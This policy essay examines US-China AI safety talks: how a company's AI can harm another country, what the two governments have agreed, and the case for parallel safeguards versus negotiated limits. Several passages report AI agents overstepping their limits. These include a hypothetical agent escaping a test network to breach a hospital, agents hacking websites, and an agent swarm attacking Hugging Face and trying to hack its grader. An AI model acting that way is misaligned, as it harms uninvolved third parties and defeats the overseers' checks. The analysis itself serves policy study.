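# What a US-China dialogue on safeguards for domestic AI companies would need to cover

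## How a company's AI system can harm another country, and what the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and in both countries companies build most of the strongest systems. In 2026 the two governments opened official talks on the risks of AI. Those talks could cover what each government requires of its own frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A government might require them to test a model before release, protect it from theft, or report accidents. Safeguards are the tests, technical limits, security measures and company procedures meant to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm.

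Although rules for domestic companies are normally a domestic matter, other countries have a stake in the rules for AI companies because AI systems and their dangers cross borders easily. Exported risk is the risk of serious harm abroad from an AI system that a country's own companies have built, released or operated. The gravest exported risk is catastrophic risk, which means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Such harm could come, for example, from biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

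A policy on exported risk would keep a home company's product from injuring people abroad, including a rival's people. Export controls are government limits on selling or giving foreigners access to goods or technology, and their usual purpose is to keep a capability out of a rival's hands. In AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and to some models. On 16 November 2026, for instance, the Trump administration announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. These controls limit who may use the chips, but not how safely anyone builds a model with them. A law that made a US developer check its models for help with biological weapons would make people in China safer without changing how many chips China has. A measure can serve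 both purposes, as when a government forbids the foreign sale of a dangerous model.

### Four routes across a border

A company's AI system can do harm abroad in at least four ways, which differ in how much the company and its government can still do once the harm has started.

In the simplest case, someone in one country misuses an open-weight model released by a company in another. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes a model that contains a good deal of knowledge about virology. A small group in Ohio downloads it, trains away its refusals of dangerous questions, and uses it to work out how to grow and spread a pathogen. The first people to fall ill are Americans. Only the Chinese government had full authority over the company, and that authority was most useful before the release.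 Afterwards, Beijing can order the company to take the file down, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Washington can arrest the group in Ohio if it finds them in time. It can also shut the company out of the US market, but that would punish the company without undoing the harm.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Suppose a criminal gang in a third country opens accounts under false names with a provider in California and has the model write software that disables the pumps of a waterworks in Chengdu. China suffers the harm, but the United States has authority over the provider. Even after releasing the model, the provider can still read its logs, refuse further requests and close the accounts. The Chinese authorities can request these steps but cannot order them. Blocking the service inside China would not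 help, because the gang is elsewhere. The records that might identify the gang are also in California, under US law.

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose a company in Shenzhen sets an agent to look for weaknesses in a closed test network, and the agent gets out through a gap in the enclosure and breaks into the records of a hospital in Texas. The Chinese government can order the company to stop the agent, though the company may not be able to. The US government sees an intrusion from Chinese addresses and has to guess what it is. In November 2026, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China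 AI safety talks*. The example is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

Finally, a model can reach people its developer never chose. Hackers might copy the parameters of an unreleased US model from the developer's servers and sell them to a gang, which then robs banks in Shanghai. Or a company might use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of someone else's, which can copy the abilities without copying the safeguards. Authority is split in these cases, since the US government can demand better security from the original developer, while the government of the thief or copier can act against them if it wants to. The harm may fall on either country or a third, and may well fall on the country where the model was first trained. Distillation involves two companies under two governments, and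 each government can plausibly say that the other's company was the careless one.

These cases are a matter for diplomacy because one country's government can act to prevent the harm, while another country's population suffers it. A government has strong reasons to protect its own residents and weaker ones to give up money and competitive advantage for the safety of foreigners. Protecting its own residents can also protect foreigners, however. A pathogen released in Ohio would not stay there, and a Chinese developer's model is as available to a criminal in Wuhan as to one in Cleveland, so a rule that Beijing made only to protect China would also protect Americans. A government has less reason to act when a company's product mainly endangers people abroad, for example because those who misuse it choose targets in the rival country.

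### The official record, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Diplomats distinguish Track 1, talks between governments, from Track 2, unofficial talks between experts. The United States and China held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles relations with the United States, led the Chinese side. Four agencies with technical knowledge supported it: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

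Geopolitechs infers from the make-up of the delegations and the two public summaries that the two sides came to the talks with different jobs, a persuasive interpretation. The Americans had come to discuss particular hazards and the misuse of AI, and they raised misuse by China. The Chinese diplomats seem to have regarded the meeting as a way to support the whole relationship, much as both countries had once used climate talks. From that standpoint, the largest AI problem between the two countries was the US restriction on chips, and the Chinese side objected to it. Neither delegation was there to settle the other's complaint. They also disagreed about the forum for any worldwide rules, as China wanted the United Nations at the centre and the United States did not endorse that. They issued no joint statement and announced no project. The tone was friendly, with Washington calling the talks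 "candid and constructive" and Beijing calling them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the two governments' first substantive agreement on AI in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". This was the first time the leaders of the two countries had formally stated a limit on AI. But governments decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the statement does not restrict what companies may build or release.

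Official interest in Washington then cooled, and the bargaining over AI was mostly about chips. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, exposed serious security flaws in software, and officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt the financial system. On 14 May, during President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This comes close to addressing exported risk from theft and misuse by outsiders, but it would not cover an agent that escapes without anyone intending harm. Bessent also did not present the protocol as an exchange between equals. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026)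 reports that he did not think there would be talks if China were in the lead, and that he spoke of writing in American practices and values and then rolling them out "to the world". In the same interview, he described US companies' cooperation with their government as voluntary.

On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI at the summit and had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. His statement, as Geopolitechs reproduces it, does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The White House had not formally announced any AI dialogue by then. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a promise that the two countries would support each other as hosts of APEC (China) and the G20 (the United States). Trump told Fox News that he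 wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other".

So in May one government had described the content of the talks and the other a procedure, and the procedure came first. In September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, AI appeared on the agenda of the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two governments had held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, chaired the September dialogue together, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. In Geneva, security officials had represented one side and diplomats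 the other, whereas now the economic officials who negotiate tariffs handled AI for both. This partly corrects the Geneva mismatch, because the two leads have matching responsibilities and real authority. It also puts AI risk in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, where either side could trade one for another.

The two governments made two commitments during the state visit of 23 to 25 September, and everything since has been based on them. Each government published its own version. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence in general,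 not a future, more powerful kind. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, quoted in The Straits Times, has a "China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items and places the next round in November.

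The two texts agree closely on substance but differ on the name. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "SI", while the Chinese text went on using "AI". The difference is minor, but it shows that a point one government announced as settled can be missing from the other's document. More importantly, neither text commits anyone to much. The dialogue exists to exchange views. The governments announced the incident channel, a line of communication for serious events involving AI, without publicly explaining which events would qualify or what one side would have to tell the other. Lack of time was part of the reason, at least according to the Chinese side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, reports that a person involved in the negotiations said time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to move on to specific questions in November.

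On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before developers release them, and for making sure that people's judgment stays in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning that the two countries would go on competing. His remark about testing is the closest any official statement has come so far to addressing company safeguards, because developers are responsible for testing before release. For an open-weight model, that is also the last chance to keep the model from spreading. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and it concerned an exchange of methods. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*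 (2026) reports that he called for wider cooperation in trade, science and culture, and attributes the plan to compare testing standards to Bessent.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, beside the APEC summit, for about an hour. The two accounts of this meeting differ more than those of the September one. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese summary did not mention chips. The US government had published no account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared after the talks.

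The American account came from television and a press briefing. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An army that let software choose targets within a battle already under way would break the first promise but might keep the second. The US broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement, and by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's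 account but does not confirm it.

Trump went further on the same day, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, records that he gave no details of their content, timing or how they would apply. At the APEC summit that week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no contradiction if by guardrails he means an arrangement between two presidents. Until one of the governments sets out the guardrails in a text, they are only a stated intention.

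In September both governments agreed to establish the incident channel, and on 10 November Bessent treated it as settled. After Shenzhen, however, The Straits Times described an agreement "in principle to explore" a mechanism for notifying incidents, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is less definite, though the newspaper may simply have been cautious in its wording. Nobody has publicly reported that the channel is in operation.

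### The November round and the G20 in Miami

There is no confirmation that the round of talks due in November took place. UDN reported on 21 November that both sides had settled on the 27th and were preparing the meeting within the trade mechanism, but cited no official document for the date. Three days later, a picture caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin still gave only November as the date. Press coverage to the end of that week reports no meeting.

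The silence is only weak evidence that the meeting did not happen, because China's Commerce Ministry announces such events at varying speed. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry made it public the next day, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reported. The new bilateral Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and the ministry was discussing it by 19 November. A similar delay would push news of an AI round on 27 November into December. The two governments planned a round and the press reported a date for it, but no result has been made public.

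The two presidents will probably next meet at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort, with international economic and security challenges as its announced theme, according to Soha's *Tổng thống Trump nói tất cả lãnh đạo G20 sẽ đến Mỹ*. As early as July, unnamed sources were describing it as a backdrop for a Trump-Xi meeting, according to Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The theme would leave room for AI, and the summit is a natural occasion to publish terms for the incident channel or to say what the joint guardrails are.

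However, chip controls and trade will compete with AI risk for time. Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the chip restrictions of 16 November, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's team needed to negotiate "night and day" before Miami, referring to the chip controls. Unless officials have done the detailed work beforehand, the Miami meeting will probably produce no more on AI risk than another general statement.

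### What the governments have not agreed

The wording common to both governments' published statements covers only an exchange of views and a channel for incidents. Neither government has said what counts as an incident, who would answer at each end, or how quickly one side must warn the other. The channel would operate after something had gone wrong, so it would be most useful for a runaway agent or a hosted model under attack by criminals, where a company can still intervene. If the incident involved an open-weight model, one government could warn the other, but the company could not recall the model.

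The two governments have agreed on less about prevention. They have no shared list of the risks that count as severe and no shared test for them. Bessent's proposed exchange would let each side learn how the other evaluates its models, but it would not require either to evaluate any particular model or to hold back one that did badly. The agreed wording does not mention open-weight releases, theft or distillation. It also provides no verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other does what it says, though the two have not yet made many promises to verify.

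Above all, neither government has announced any duty to the other concerning its own companies. Each may have domestic rules, but it can tighten or drop them as it likes. If a developer in either country released a dangerous model, its government would not have broken any public commitment from these talks, even if all the damage occurred in the other country. Gilad Abiri addressed this gap in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), proposing that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

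## The case for parallel safeguards and exchange without bargaining

Some analysts want each government to regulate its own developers for its own security, and to use the talks to explain what it does and learn to do it better. They do not think the dialogue needs to create duties between the two governments, at least at first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects each country to make the most important decisions domestically, whatever the other does. The September announcements fit this approach, since they provide for an exchange of views and an incident channel but set no rules for companies.

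He argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. The record supports him. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly any reasonable person would argue the opposite. He adds that counting missiles is much easier than counting algorithms, let alone working out everything an algorithm can do. Chris McGuire, another former US official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. McGuire would like the talks to produce some limits on both countries' AI, so he has no obvious motive for understating what is possible.

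The case for safeguards without a deal rests on each government wanting its own systems to be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out that a loss of control would threaten the developer's own country as well as its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that the United States should hold back where doing so benefits itself, not as a favour to its adversaries. Such safeguards need no matching law in the other country. In an article summarised in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro says the two countries could share research, incident reports and safety tests without aligning their regulations.

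Sheehan also doubts that anyone yet knows what the right rules would be. Even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so he cares more about both countries getting better at it than about them doing the same things. A rule agreed this year might commit both countries to a test that misses the danger. The United States has a longer tradition of technical safety research, and China has several years of experience making companies register and test their models, so each could learn from the other without copying its system.

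The talks would also show each side what precautions the other takes. Without that knowledge, Sheehan writes, leaders "will understandably assume the worst", and a government that believes its rival has abandoned all caution has a reason to abandon its own. Talks can correct this belief only if it is false, and a delegation that found the other country's safeguards as poor as it had feared would go home more worried.

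None of this depends on trust, which Sheehan considers both unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants each side to be confident that the other understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them, which does not require believing in its good intentions. Suppose Chinese officials say they take the danger of AI-designed pathogens very seriously and test for it. The Americans cannot take their word for it, but they can ask what the test involves, what result counts as a failure and what a company must do after a failure. Officials who have never worked on the problem will struggle to answer. Good answers would not prove that China will act, so Sheehan would combine them with a sober analysis of China's interests to estimate what it is likely to do.

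### When it pays to share a safety technique

Sheehan imagines a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The United States, he thinks, would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody has a scale on which a technique could score 25 percent, but the example becomes clearer if "safer" means a lower yearly chance of disaster. Say, with invented figures, that a Chinese model has a 4 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the United States $500 billion. The technique lowers the chance to 3 in 1,000, which is worth $500 million a year to the United States. Sharing it is in the American interest if facing a slightly better Chinese model costs the United States less than that in lost sales and military advantage. In general, a country gains by sharing if

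0.25 × p × L > C

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster from the rival's model, L is the loss that the disaster would cause in the sharing country, and C is the yearly cost to that country of the rival's 2 percent gain. The rival gets both the safety and the capability, so it should be glad to accept unless it suspects a trap.

L leaves out losses in other countries, so the United States would have little selfish reason to share a technique that only prevents accidents confined to China. The sum also assumes that the rival adopts the whole technique. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety method that also improves performance. Developers using this method steer a model's training with people's ratings of its answers. A company could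 use it to make a model more helpful without training it to refuse dangerous requests.

A developer may also use its model more widely once the model is safer. If the company ran a third more copies, each with the same reduced risk, the yearly chance of disaster would return to about 4 in 1,000, and the United States would have improved a rival's model without making disaster less likely.

Repeated sharing could also help a rival catch up. Ten such techniques, if their effects multiplied, would cut the risk by about 94 percent and raise capability by about 22 percent. The safety gain would far outweigh the added capability unless it let the rival draw level with the leader. In the model of international races in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state in a moderately hostile rivalry uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Help that closed the gap could therefore remove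 a reason for caution. Sheehan recognises that the two governments would have to keep monitoring the balance between safety and capability.

The easiest techniques to share add almost nothing to capability. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are harder to share safely, since working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. If the details are too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that the experts discuss general approaches to testing instead.

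### Testing methods and talks without negotiation

Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would nevertheless begin with testing for extreme risks. Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, notes that tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardised, and that models keep changing after release. He would have the two sides compare how they organise red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously in order to test it. They should not reveal the prompts they use to get models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge, in biology for instance, that they feed into models. Developers would help the US government judge what it could safely disclose, though officials would have to remember that companies have their own interests.

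Singer and the AI researcher Christina Knight go into more detail in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. One of their examples is the wet-lab proxy study, in which researchers put people with different levels of expertise in a secure laboratory and measure whether an AI system helps them make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than the published literature would. The two countries could discuss laboratory security, and which harmless experiment can stand in for a dangerous one, without revealing how their experts get the model to help. They could also discuss safeguards that work from outside a model, such as content filters and limits on use, but Knight and Singer would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

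Even with these limits, other topics may be easier to start with than testing. Bucknall and colleagues, who include Singer, examined how cooperation on safety research could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judged evaluations harder to share than research on verification or written protocols, partly because protocols record what both sides already know. An exchange about how to organise a test is safer because it resembles a protocol, but it will also teach an experienced tester less.

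In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) treat the form of the talks as most important. They propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. The experts would compare ways of finding and reducing a short list of risks, which might include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures such as defective code that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Neither side would offer a measure in exchange for one from the other.

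MacCarthy and Schonander do not want either country to adopt a safeguard only because the other has agreed to do so or has made some other concession. This makes sense, because a government that expects a concession in return for a safety rule has a reason to withhold the rule until it gets one, and to drop the rule if the deal fails. Sheehan likewise thinks a government will not solve a hard and changing problem if it works on it only as a half-hearted concession, and he would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety for chips.

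MacCarthy and Schonander use the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as the model for any understanding the talks might produce. Neither president made human control conditional on the other's agreement, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Even this can be slow, as Sullivan recalled more than a year of talks. The statement was also an easy case, since neither government gave up anything it wanted. A rule that delayed a profitable AI model would be a harder test of their approach.

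The authors disagree about where an exchange should lead. Suppose the experts found that both countries used much the same test for whether a model helps with pathogens, and someone proposed a common pass mark. Knight and Singer would probably welcome it, because they want common safety baselines like those that Boeing and Airbus observe while competing for customers. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement on it as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably call it premature, because they do not want the parties to aim even for shared norms. They would postpone red lines and limits on releases until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The authors also disagree about what to discuss. Singer would keep to extreme risks, while Sheehan also wants Americans to learn from the mechanisms of Chinese regulation.

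### Objections and replies

A government that acts only for its own country may neglect harm its companies cause abroad. Suppose a test would cost a developer $100 million and prevent expected losses of $60 million at home and $90 million abroad. The test would prevent $150 million in expected losses worldwide, more than it costs, but a government that counted only the losses at home would not require it.

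Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem among companies. Each of three competing labs gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In his scenario, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative. Governments face a version of the same problem, although a government has more people to protect than a company does. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that restrains its own industry alone is exposed to foreign progress, while mutual restraint benefits both countries.

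Defenders of the parallel approach can reply that most safeguards set a developer back far less than slowing down would. Testing a model for help with pathogens should reduce a developer's lead only slightly, and it protects people at home as well. Exchange can also make a safeguard cheaper. If foreign experts showed the developer how to run the $100 million test for $50 million, the developer's government would have reason to require the test for the home country's sake alone. This reply works well for inexpensive precautions against dangers that would reach home, but it is much weaker for expensive precautions or for products whose victims would nearly all be foreigners.

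Talks without commitments may also leave companies' behaviour unchanged. Knight and Singer offer an encouraging precedent from gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised changes to genes that pass to offspring, and brought many of its rules into line with those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. Knight and Singer describe international encouragement but no bargain. But China was responding to a worldwide scandal, in a field where stricter rules did little to weaken its position against the United States. AI safeguards would ideally be in place before any scandal, and they would apply to the field where the two countries compete hardest.

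Research on technology races only partly supports the hope that visibility will calm the competition. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies that face a high risk of disaster relative to profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and imperfect monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Better information should help there. But in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revealing rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds experimental evidence that being behind leads people to take more risks. Sheehan wants the two sides to reveal their safeguards, but test results can also reveal capabilities. If one country disclosed that a model had failed a test for pathogen design, the other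 would learn that the model was good at designing pathogens. That supports Singer's preference for sharing methods, though a government that sees only methods learns less about how dangerous the other's models are.

Free exchange may also give up leverage, because a country cannot trade knowledge it has already shared for another country's restraint. In the model of *The IAEA Solution*, a leading country can sometimes share technical discoveries in return for a lagging country's promise not to pursue one kind of technology, and both then have reason to keep the pact. But demands for restraint may make China less willing to talk. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes the challenge as persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. MacCarthy and Schonander expect the same suspicion if Washington uses the talks to press China to restrict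 its open models.

Even without bargaining, politics can disrupt an exchange. Ten years ago China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps keep unofficial expert talks going.

A government may also describe safeguards that it does not enforce. Sheehan's questions would expose officials who do not understand a risk, but a regulator with an excellent test might answer every question well and still waive the test for a company that the government wants to win. Foreign experts can download an open-weight model and try its safeguards, but they cannot do the same with an unreleased model on a company's own computers. The best reply is that deception does limited damage if neither country relaxes its safeguards because of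 what it hears. The United States would go on testing its own models whether or not China told the truth. But the talks can calm the race only to the extent that each government believes the other and acts differently as a result.

Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He does not say how they would recognise that the approach was falling short. A breach of a treaty limit can serve as a warning, but under the parallel approach neither government has promised the other anything, so the first clear sign of failure might be a serious accident.

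## The case for negotiated limits, from a technological lead or by verified treaty

Other analysts want the two governments to make promises to each other about their AI companies, but disagree about how to secure those promises. One group wants the United States to extend its lead in AI and then negotiate from that position. Another wants a treaty that stops companies in both countries from building the most powerful systems until someone knows how to control them.

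### Pulling ahead before bargaining

Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit in Beijing, he argues that China will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith while it thinks it can catch up. He put the US lead at eight months. He thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. He also expects it to regard any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists blame for weakening the Soviet Union.

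McGuire would therefore change Beijing's incentives before seeking an agreement. The talks would deal only with safety, while Washington ran a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the gaps through which Chinese companies still buy, smuggle or rent US chips, or make their own with US equipment. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year, and that much tighter controls could widen the US lead to 18 or 24 months.

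McGuire also says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a factor of four and a 24-month lead a factor of 64. Capability has no agreed unit, so the figures should not be taken literally, but they show why he expects a wider gap to change the bargaining. Beijing would begin to see American AI as a profound threat to its security, and might then accept limits on its own developers in return for even modest limits on American ones. He expects Beijing to keep such an agreement for fear that the United States, with its better models, would detect a breach and retaliate.

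This policy would affect chip makers and cloud providers first, because they would lose Chinese customers. Rules for US developers would come next. According to the publication Domino Theory, McGuire told Politico that a lead would leave the United States free to write the AI regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. China would not have to impose new rules on its companies until it signed an agreement, and would then have to hold them to rules designed largely by the United States.

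McGuire does not say what those rules should contain. In Mallaby's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he accepted that the United States should regulate open-weight models at home if it considers them a serious danger. He added that free-speech law and a strong lobby would make this difficult, and that staying ahead of China came first. His plan depends on Washington eventually regulating its own developers, because if it only widened its lead, it would have no rules to press on China.

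### Using a lead to buy time

Anthropic, the US developer of Mythos, published the policy memo *2028* (2026) on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. It warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten chip controls and deter distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the leading US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

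Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the measures it recommends would also protect its business. Its claim about close races is plausible and fits the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people who fell behind took more risks. But US companies also race each other. They were already months ahead of China in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A larger lead over China would not have removed the pressure from competitors in California.

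Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants to deal with that pressure too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks it has drastically sped up progress since the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

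Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He does not mean a halt to training. As a first step, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

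Amodei followed this with a second essay on what the law should require. Its principles for legislation, as listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These duties for US developers are much more specific than those McGuire proposes, and Washington could impose them without waiting for China.

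However, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could move ahead, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*. Suppose the lead is G months of progress at full speed, US developers slow to a fraction s of full speed, and Chinese developers advance at a fraction c. If c is larger than s, China draws level after

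T = G / (c − s)

months. By then the United States has gained T × (1 − s) months of extra time for safety work. With McGuire's eight-month lead, US developers at half speed and Chinese developers at full speed, China draws level after 16 months and the United States has gained eight. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer, but the gain would still be eight months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so a lead of this size would not be enough.

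Chip controls could make the lead last longer. If they held Chinese developers to three-quarters of full speed, the same lead would last 32 months and give the United States 16 months of extra time. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chip controls partly answer this objection, because the United States can do both if the controls slow China more than US companies slow themselves. Otherwise the slowdown gradually uses up the lead, and the two countries end up in the close race that Anthropic fears. The United States would also lose the advantage that McGuire wants to bargain with.

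Amodei's proposed agreements with China range from narrow to sweeping. The easiest would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. More ambitious ones would have both countries test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A full pause would be the hardest, because a country that secretly kept going could gain an enormous advantage. According to Kumari, he thinks any agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on helping with biological weapons easily meets this standard and so makes a good starting point, since a country that broke it would gain little over its rival. A speed limit would be harder to agree because it would depend on measuring progress inside another country's laboratories.

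### Whether a lead gives leverage

Bessent's view that the talks depend on the American lead may explain why Washington is comfortable talking, but it is little help in predicting what China would concede. By McGuire's own account, China had long sought an AI dialogue in the hope of gaining access to technology. Its participation is therefore weak evidence that the American lead has made it more willing to accept limits.

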